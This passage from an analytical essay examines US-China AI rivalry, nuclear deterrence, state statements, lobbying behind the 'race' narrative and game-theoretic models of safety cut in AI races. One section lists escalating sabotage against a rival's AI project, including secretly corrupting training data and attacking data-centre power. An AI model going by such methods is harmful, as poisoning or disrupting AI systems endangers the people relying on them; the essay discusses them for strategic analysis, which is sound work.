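These are strong reasons to doubt that any government could be confident of disarming a nuclear rival. But a government might attack without that confidence, and Fearon grants that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed until the other side adapted. Even then, he doubts that many leaders would take the risk.

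His argument also applies only to a state's survival, and a state can lose a great deal and still survive. Fearon accepts that the first state to apply AGI on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival doesn't consider vital, and that a one-sided ability to break into an enemy's military networks could greatly strengthen a conventional attack in the short run. Some form of subnuclear dominance therefore remains possible. How far it would extend depends partly on whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer may differ between land warfare and cyber operations. Fearon guesses that AI favours defence on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Hendrycks and colleagues think it favours attack in cyber operations against power and water systems, whose operators sometimes take years to install security fixes.

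### Disagreements among the RAND and Perry World House contributors

Most of the volume's contributors doubt that AGI will simply give one state control over the others, but they disagree about the main danger. Fearon worries mainly that AGI could help small groups build biological or chemical weapons and spread distrust. Brundage takes rivalry between states more seriously. He thinks a state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, or to grow so much faster that the balance of power would change permanently.

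Karl Mueller's contribution suggests how both could be right. He argues that leaders act on what they believe AGI will do, even if they are wrong. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that expects one may still attack. He therefore advises the front-runner not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether reaching AGI faster would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other can do, so shortening it would leave less time for a fatal misjudgement. Kreps adds that AGI might later help governments foresee how a crisis would unfold. Brundage argues that racing through this period makes everyone less careful and gives governments less time to respond. Their timetables also differ widely. Writing in 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years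 away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to observe each other's progress. She assumes moderate openness, but admits that a state which discloses its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't. Since a state that believes a decisive advantage is possible has the most reason to hide its progress, a faster race might shorten the period of uncertainty but make the uncertainty greater while it lasts.

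### Whose values would prevail?

Who wins could matter even if the winner did not dominate other states. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Bill Drexel argues that the leading AI power will shape the answers to major moral questions. He focuses on the rules of war, state power over citizens, human genetic engineering and the management of catastrophic risks. China has invested heavily in AI for surveillance and censorship, and has a growing market for it abroad. Drexel fears that competition would lower standards if the United States and China were nearly equal, so he wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible.

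This gives the United States a reason to care about winning that doesn't depend on conquest. China's government presumably has a similar reason, since it would not want American values to prevail. Their disagreement over whether surveillance should be normal may well be zero-sum.

However, a better model doesn't automatically spread the values of the country that made it. CNAS itself finds that American technology companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian surveillance and sometimes support it. It also rates the two powers' influence over the rules of war as only medium, because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI for the battlefield. China could also keep using its existing surveillance systems at home even if it lost the race to build better models.

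The argument about "the winner's values" also depends on the winning state still answering to its people. Fearon observes that if AGI really conferred unlimited power, no institution would be strong enough for people to trust their own government with it. The values that prevailed might then be those of whoever controlled the system. If the winner lost control of it, as Katzke and Futerman fear, they might be nobody's. The argument is strongest for an American lead that is large but limited enough for the country's courts and elections to keep functioning.

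### Sabotage as a brake on the front-runner

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that fell behind would attack the front-runner's project, whereas the arithmetic above assumed it would keep working on its own AI. Rivals would have a motive to stop the project whether or not the front-runner could control a superintelligence, because losing control would endanger every state and keeping it would still endanger the rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

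"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly drastic measures that a rival could take. The rival would begin by spying. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes on the data centre, and finally threats against other targets. Data centres would be hard to protect, because building underground takes three to five times as long as normal construction and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If every government understood this, none would try for a monopoly.

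This may already restrain governments to some extent, but there are several reasons to doubt that it could do so reliably:

- **Rivals may not see the danger in time.** Missiles are visible and countable. Progress in AI is mostly in code and data, as Kreps points out, so a state might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The crucial improvement could also take place inside a company that looked the same from outside.
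- **A small attack may achieve too little, and a large one may start a war.** Mueller notes that America's AI industry is big and spread across many sites, so crippling it by force would take more than a few pinpricks. An attack on that scale might provoke nuclear retaliation. A hidden attack is safer, but usually does less damage.
- **The two sides may not be equally deterred.** A state that is losing the race might welcome an exchange of sabotage that set both programmes back, because it would lose less. The threat of retaliation in kind would then fail to restrain it.
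- **The laggard may prefer to copy.** Mueller suggests that China might let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, steal or imitate the results, and aim to put them to better use.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also suggests that sabotage threats may be the default, but warns that they could escalate to real attacks on data centres and chip supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff needs maintenance and propose three measures, each requiring some cooperation between rivals: governments would agree on what each step of escalation means, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping the rules.

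Sabotage makes a lasting monopoly less likely, because the front-runner can't count on an undisturbed lead. But a government that expects sabotage might hide its work or hurry to finish before an attack, so the threat might not make the race any safer, even if it prevents anyone from winning.

### What would change the estimate

The winner's advantage is how much better it is to win a race than to lose it, if the race ends safely. When that advantage is at its maximum, the safe outcomes are zero-sum. For the advantage to be large, AI research would have to speed up sharply, rivals would have to fail to catch up or interfere, and the front-runner would then have to turn its lead into a weapon that works against nuclear powers.

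The gap in capability is the easiest to track. The estimated chance of lasting dominance should rise if developers handed most of their research to AI, progress accelerated, and laggards kept falling further behind on tests they could not prepare for. It should fall if laggards still reproduced new results within a few months despite that acceleration, or if automated research sped progress up only slightly because it ran short of chips and experiments. Tracking the gap would require developers to disclose how good their unreleased models are, since any widening would appear in those models first.

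Economic evidence would take longer to appear. If one country's output kept growing faster than its rival's because its firms had better models, that would count against Ding. It would support him if the country with the second-best models adopted AI more widely and grew just as fast.

Military evidence matters most, and governments will hide much of it. A demonstrated ability to track missile submarines continuously, or to enter a nuclear command system that has no connection to outside networks, would be stronger evidence of the winner's advantage than any test score. So would signs that the other side could not replace the forces or systems that had become vulnerable. If nuclear powers kept restoring their ability to retaliate as quickly as new AI threatened it, a state that came second would be worse off but could still survive.

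## Do Washington and Beijing see AI as a zero-sum contest?

American leaders often talk as if coming second in AI meant losing, while Chinese leaders say that nobody has to lose. Both have also said things that don't fit this contrast. Public statements are also weak evidence of what a government believes. A president may talk of a race because he wants support for new data centres, and the leader of a country that is behind may talk of cooperation because he wants the country ahead to share.

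### The American statements

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". According to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2025), the administration combined light regulation with efforts to strengthen American dominance and export more technology to allies. Allies will buy that technology only if they gain from it, so the strategy could have been zero-sum only towards China.

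Both American parties have talked about beating China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites President Biden's January 2025 farewell address, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead the development of AI. At a Senate hearing that May, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China.

On 13 September 2026, when some of the leading AI developers were calling for a slower pace, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. He repeated the slogan in capital letters on social media the next day. The slogan does not specify what happens to the loser. But according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026), Trump said at a White House event on 29 September that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, and perhaps no second place, which is close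 to the definition of a zero-sum contest.

Cruz said in the same month that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Many Americans would share that preference, but like Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway, it leaves out the case in which neither side builds anything. Cruz could answer that China will build the robots whatever America does. That may be true, but it is a claim about Chinese intentions and needs its own evidence.

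Trump has also made statements that point the other way. When he used the slogan on 13 September, he accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on AI. By early October, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'*, 2026). A day later, in Washington, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super", but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). At the same press conference, he put the United States first and China second and said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's new name for AI. The Chinese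 state newspaper Global Times reported this last remark, crediting CBS News, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

If joint guardrails would make both countries better off, the contest isn't zero-sum, and Trump's statements can't all be strictly true. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times, offers a reading that makes them consistent. He thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with Beijing while keeping its technological lead. On this view, the two countries compete for rank but share an interest in avoiding a disaster, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did after both had large nuclear forces.

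The administration is also divided over how to keep its lead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. Trump has said he wants to sell only older chips and could accept selling none, but he warned that China would then make its own. Someone who cares only about America's position relative to China could also favour selling chips, if refusing would lead China to build an industry that made it stronger in the long run.

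### The Chinese statements

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2018, Xi ordered the country to take the "high ground" in the most important AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Both goals concern China's rank among countries, although more than one country could be "a world leader". A later programme, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, from factories to public services.

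Chinese leaders instead emphasise shared access to AI when they speak to foreigners. In July 2025, days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan in Shanghai and proposed a new international organisation for AI. He warned that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies, InfoCom reported. A year later in the same city, Xi said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and urged others to use open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices".

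In Washington in September 2026, Xi urged the United States and China not to let their relationship become a zero-sum contest, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. He said they could avoid the "Thucydides trap", the supposed tendency of rising and established powers to end up at war. He also said that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control.

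But Beijing has not offered to slow down. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that month for a slower pace and for democracies to keep their lead over autocracies, the Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. That view is understandable, since Amodei's proposal combined slowing down with keeping China behind.

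China's offers of cooperation may themselves be part of a competition for influence. Xi has proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS, a group of large developing economies, partly as an alternative to expensive Western systems. Countries that adopt Chinese models get something useful, and China gains influence over them. A country that is behind in AI also has a reason to praise openness, because it has more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from it. Xi's statements may be sincere, but he would have had good reason to make them even if he saw AI as a contest for rank.

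### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, rejects as fiction the American account in which China is racing to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance over other states. He doesn't deny that China competes in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which he says this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In another passage, which appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

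Several analysts agree that China's aim differs from America's. In MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that Beijing is focused on using AI across its economy. She thinks China could gain a lot of leverage by making capable AI cheap and ubiquitous, even if America stayed ahead at the frontier. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a series of sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the Chinese companies with the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military.

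Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, disagrees. She told the BBC that China "very much sees it as a race" and regards AI as a "power maximiser". The 2017 plan and Xi's order of 2018 support at least her claim that China sees a race. So does a Reuters report, cited in "The three main doctrines", that China had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. A government that saw AI as an ordinary industry would have less reason to worry about what its engineers might reveal abroad.

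China's AI spending is harder to interpret. The state-owned Bank of China announced in 2025 that it would put 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, into the AI industry, but a country needs chips and data centres both to train a superintelligence and to run ordinary AI in millions of offices and factories. The amount spent on a few very large training runs would be better evidence of Beijing's aim than the total.

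Open-weight models are somewhat better evidence that Beijing does not expect the best model to bring lasting dominance. If it did, it probably wouldn't want Chinese companies to let rivals download their strongest models, as they have often done. However, these companies are behind, and releasing free models is one way to win users. American export controls also limit their access to the chips they would need to race for the lead, so their behaviour may reflect what they can do rather than what Beijing wants. This evidence would be much weaker if Chinese companies began to keep their best models secret as they caught up.

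Beijing's refusal to slow down also fits both views. A government racing for superintelligence would refuse, but so would one that thought its own companies were too far behind to cause the catastrophe Americans fear. Rapley explains the Chinese position in roughly the second way.

On the public evidence, China wants to be a leading AI power, but there is little sign of a crash programme to build superintelligence first. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology widely, China's programme is still a serious bid for power. But it would affect deployment differently from a race to superintelligence, because a country that expects to gain over decades has reason to put AI into many workplaces and much less reason to skip a few months of testing on its most advanced model.

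### Who promoted the race story?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* claims that American technology companies spread the story of a race with China because it helped them win government contracts and avoid regulation. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by its journalist, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other co-authors.

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had earlier warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, argued that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Both companies wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and its request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021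 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

In debates over regulation, arguments about competition with China go back at least to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often appealed to hostility between countries. It also finds that several senators adopted the link these witnesses had made between unrestricted AI development and American values.

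These documents show that companies made the argument and that some of them later got what they asked for, but not that the executives disbelieved it or that the Pentagon would have spent less if they hadn't made it. We also can't infer much from the ceiling on Palantir's contracts about how much of the work related to China. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe the argument and have legitimate concerns.

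More importantly, a story can be useful to the people who tell it and still be true, so the race story has to be judged by the evidence about China. The Chinese documents discussed above support a modest version, in which China wants to lead the world in AI, much better than they support the version about superintelligence and permanent dominance. People can easily mistake evidence for the first version for evidence for the second, and lobbyists have little reason to point out the difference.

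American businesses also disagree about whether AI is a zero-sum contest. The idea of a race with China helped justify export controls, which cost Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sales in China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, supported selling chips to China and had a great deal of money at stake. In April 2026 he blamed the treatment of China as an adversary for the lack of contact between the two countries' researchers.

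The story of an AI race came from research institutes as well as companies. Transformer traces the export controls of October 2022 partly to officials who came from such institutes and worried about the arrival of AGI. One of the institutes, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder. These interests don't refute the story, since nearly everyone who has spoken about the race has an interest in it, including the Chinese Foreign Ministry, which holds that the threat is only a narrative.

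### Zero-sum thinking as a habit of mind

People can also see a contest as zero-sum without anyone lobbying them. Psychologists call this zero-sum thinking and measure it by asking people how much they agree with general statements. *Belief in a Zero-Sum Game as a Social Axiom* (Różycka-Tran, Boski and Wojciszke, 2015) compared answers from 37 countries to statements such as "Successes of some people are usually failures of others". People in poorer countries agreed more on average, as did people of lower social status.

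They may have been right, because in a village with a fixed amount of land and no economic growth, one family can get more only if another gets less. To find a bias toward zero-sum thinking, researchers have to use a situation they know isn't zero-sum.

Meegan (2010), in *Zero-sum bias*, found that students can treat high grades as limited even when they are not. Participants attended a university that marks work against a fixed standard, so one student's high grade takes nothing away from anyone else. They saw the presentation grades that most of a class had already received and predicted the next student's grade. After many high grades, they were more likely to predict a low one, as if the high grades were running out. Many low grades did not lead them to predict a high one, so the bias seems to appear when people see others receive something desirable.

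These studies don't show whether Trump or Xi has wrongly judged AI to be zero-sum. Neither covered political leaders' views on AI, and a person may believe that life in general isn't zero-sum while thinking that military power is. The students guessing a grade also had little at stake and no advisers. But the research does show that zero-sum intuitions can be wrong, so a government should check them before acting on them. For example, a Chinese model that does well on a test can feel like an American loss, even if Americans can download it and use it.

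### How a false belief can start a race

Suppose that the United States and China are in the trust dilemma described in the first section, where each prefers restraint as long as the other holds back. Washington wrongly believes that Beijing sees the contest as zero-sum and will race whatever happens, so Washington races. Beijing had been willing to hold back, but it now races as well, because holding back alone is its worst outcome. American officials then see China racing, as they predicted, and have no reason to suspect that they caused it.

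In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article for the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná describes something like a security dilemma. American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs stronger restrictions. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel forced to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

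There is some evidence that each country's moves prompt a response from the other. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules repeatedly. According to The Cairo Review, Huawei has since worked to rebuild China's whole chip supply chain, and by May 2025 Beijing had retaliated with bans on exports of critical minerals. Trump described the same reaction when he said that China will make any chips it can't buy. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, in turn, led to new calls for deregulation in the United States.

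It is hard to show that a false belief started the cycle. American fears rose sharply in 2017 because of a real Chinese plan to lead the world in AI, and China might have built its own chip industry anyway, only more slowly. Uncertainty about the other side is enough to create a security dilemma, even if no one is mistaken. Paraná's account also suits the Chinese government because it begins with America's actions.

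Even if a false belief that the contest is zero-sum starts a race, the belief remains false, because both states would still gain by stopping together. Over time, though, the race could change what the two governments want and how much they depend on each other. Years of hostility could make each government care more about its lead, which would move the trust dilemma towards a zero-sum game. Cutting trade has a similar effect, because a country that makes its own chips and refines its own minerals loses less if the other is ruined. The damage to both sides then becomes a weaker reason to limit the rivalry.

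A government can also be caught in this cycle without holding the zero-sum view. Xi may sincerely reject it, but he has heard President Trump say there will be a winner and a loser, and he has to plan for the possibility that Trump means it. American officials who have read Xi's 2018 order can make the same argument about him.

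## How much safety would a state give up to win?

A state that dreads losing a race may deploy an AI system that it knows to be unsafe. How much safety it gives up should depend on how bad it would be to lose and how close its rival is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a simple model, which a journal published in 2016 and later researchers have extended. The competitors are "teams", which could be companies or states. With two states, the race has four steps:

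1. Each state has a capability, a number that chance draws from a range starting at 0.
2. Each state chooses a safety level between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
3. A state's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The state with the higher score builds the AI first and wins.
4. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is equally bad for both states. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

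A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a state doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Enmity, *e*, is how much more a state values winning safely than losing to a rival whose AI is safe, so it measures how close the race is to zero-sum. At *e* = 1, the winner gets the whole benefit of AI. At lower values, the loser benefits too, so it has a reason to care whether the winner's AI is safe.

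### How the laggard limits the front-runner's safety

Suppose A is ahead of B and both know it. The lead is the difference between their capabilities. If A chooses a safety level *s*, B can overtake A only by choosing a level below *s* − lead.

If B overtakes, it wins with a safety level just under *s* − lead, and that is also its expected payoff. If B lets A win, it gets 1 − *e* when A's AI is safe and 0 when it isn't, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). B therefore overtakes if

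*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* > lead ÷ *e*. To stay in front, A has to keep its safety level at or below lead ÷ *e*. It has no reason to go lower, since that would only add danger. So, as Armstrong and colleagues also find:

winner's safety = lead ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

In one example, A has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, B could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to B, compared with 0.3 from losing, so B would overtake A. If A chose 0.4 instead, B would have to drop below 0.2 to win and would gain nothing from doing so. A therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

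| Enmity (*e*) | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The lead is 0.2 in every row, so the whole difference between an 80% chance of disaster and none comes from enmity.

Even in the top row, the race as a whole is not zero-sum. A expects 0.2 and B expects 0, but if they could make a binding commitment to full safety and toss a coin to decide who finishes first, each would expect 0.5.

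In the derivation, A's safety level depends on B's enmity, because how much B minds losing determines how far B would go to overtake. A's own enmity has no effect, since A would rather win than lose at any value of *e*. In practice, A has to guess B's enmity, and a wrong guess can be dangerous. Suppose B's true enmity is 0.2, but A believes that B sees the race as zero-sum and therefore estimates its enmity at 1. A then cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.2 to hold off a challenge that B would never have made.

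Until safety reaches its maximum, halving enmity raises the winner's safety as much as doubling the lead. But policies that widen the lead may also raise enmity. Suppose A cuts off B's supply of chips, which increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises B's enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The winner's safety then falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. Nobody has measured the lead or enmity between real states, so it is unknown whether actual export controls have had this effect.

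Whether a lead is small depends on how much time a state could save by cutting corners. If dropping every precaution would save four months, a two-month lead corresponds to 0.5 in the model. A laggard eight months behind couldn't catch up this way, so the front-runner could take every precaution however hostile the laggard was. On most estimates, Chinese models trail American ones by several months, so the pressure on the US to cut corners may be weaker than talk of a close race suggests. The pressure would be stronger if precautions took up most of a year, or if they also made the finished system less useful.

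The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer or more dangerous than for estimating the chance of disaster, so these percentages aren't forecasts. It assumes that both states understand the danger, choose their safety level once, and can't decide to stop. Nobody knows how much a given precaution reduces the danger from real AI systems.

### When a small lead decides the race

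In the Armstrong model, the state with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give the state with the lower score some chance of winning:

probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × A's lead in score))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, both states have an even chance whatever they do. If A's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, A wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 88% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the result with public information becomes the one in Armstrong and colleagues' paper.

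More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If a tiny improvement guarantees victory, a state has a strong reason to make that improvement at the expense of safety, whereas it gains little by cutting corners if luck decides most of the outcome.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the race for the atomic bomb. Around 1939, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. It was unclear whether extra effort would bring anyone closer to a weapon, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build. American scientists had begun to conceal their results, and the government greatly increased spending on the project.

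The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the United States went ahead with the first test in July 1945. This is evidence that a government will accept a small risk of global disaster for a weapon. It is weaker evidence that a race pushed it to accept that risk, because Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, had already surrendered.

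### What rivals know about each other

More information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: neither state knows anyone's capability, each knows only its own, or both know everything. If enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 3, their formulas give a chance of disaster of 0% in the first case, about 15% in the second and about 30% in the third.

A state that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when that capability is low, so the winner is dangerous only if both states are weak, which is uncommon. If each state also knows the other's capability, both cut corners whenever they are close in capability, even if both are strong.

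Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions at low enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public information has two opposite effects even when enmity is high. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are nearly level. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information except in more decisive races, those with *m* above about 6. At *m* = 6, a lead in score of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

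The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can make a state that is behind seem to be ahead. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence could not check this, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, discovered that the Soviet Union had only four.

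This supports the claim that a state will race hard against a rival it wrongly believes to be ahead. What happened next fits the model less well, because the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965 even though it knew by then that it was far ahead. The case also concerns how many weapons a state builds rather than how carefully it tests them.

AI is a mixture of the public and private cases, since rivals can compare released models but not hidden systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues' result implies that publishing more about the hidden systems could either increase or reduce safety. If the new information showed that the laggard was far behind, both sides could take fewer risks. If it showed that they were nearly tied, and both governments expected the race to be decisive, each would have more reason to give up safety for speed.

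### A laggard that deploys anyway

In the Armstrong model, the laggard chooses a lower safety level than the front-runner, but this does no direct harm because the laggard loses and never deploys its AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper its authors describe as preliminary, lets either state deploy at any time.

Each state in the model starts with a limited understanding of a new technology and learns more over time. In every period, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough reaches a point where the technology is perfectly safe, but its rival may win or cause a disaster first.

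Who takes more risk depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's inferior technology works:

| Enmity | Laggard's technology | What the laggard does | Most dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Any | Waits until the technology is safe | None |
| Moderate | Any | Waits unless it catches up | A close race |
| High | Weak | Waits unless it catches up | A close race |
| High | Fairly effective | Deploys while still behind | A race with a gap |

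In one of their examples, a state that deploys the best version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, compared with 1% for a version one level below its best. A hostile state that is behind may accept the 11% risk because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance with a 1% risk. Catching up makes it safer, whereas in the Armstrong model a smaller lead always makes the winner less safe.

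A trailing state can also make the leading state less careful. If the leading state expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system, it may deploy its own system early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

It is unclear whether China would be such a laggard. It is only a little behind, which fits the dangerous case. But if Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building superintelligence first, its enmity, as the model defines it, may be moderate, and it would have reason to wait.

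Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states refrain from deploying their most powerful versions if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance to below about 17%, both deploy them at every stage. The overall chance of a disaster rises, even though the technology is safer, because the states take more risks with it. Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, since the states are already taking as much risk as they can.

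Safety research can still help when enmity is high, because states may deploy their most powerful systems anyway. Lower enmity never increased the danger in the equilibria that Stafford and colleagues studied.

The model may exaggerate how tempted a laggard would be to deploy early. It assumes that a laggard who deploys can win however far ahead the front-runner is, as long as the front-runner hasn't already won. In a real contest, a front-runner might be able to counter an inferior system. A laggard would then gain less by deploying early and have more reason to wait or give up.

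### A race experiment with people

All these models assume that states calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more at once:

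| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But the winner, unlike the losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

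The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

The rules help explain why a high maximum risk didn't deter people. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99 points. In every version of the game, players had a strong incentive to take a small risk for a narrow lead.

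After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents' last move. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but the result was barely statistically significant. It was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being behind was associated with slightly fewer Unsafe choices. These analyses were exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm the results.

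The experiment also can't test the main claim of the Armstrong model, because Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the winner's advantage. In every version, the winner took the whole prize. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster might harm both sides. The experiment shows that people often take risks in a winner-take-all race, but it doesn't show whether they would take fewer if the loser got, say, 80 points.

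Earlier contest experiments provide some indirect evidence for the models' predictions about enmity and desperate laggards. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review, participants often took more risks when a contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they had little chance of winning. The effects varied with the rules of the contest.

### What happens when successful strategies spread

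In evolutionary models, members of a population tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new, so no one has to calculate the best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han applied this approach to their game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move but differ in whether they start with Safe or Unsafe.

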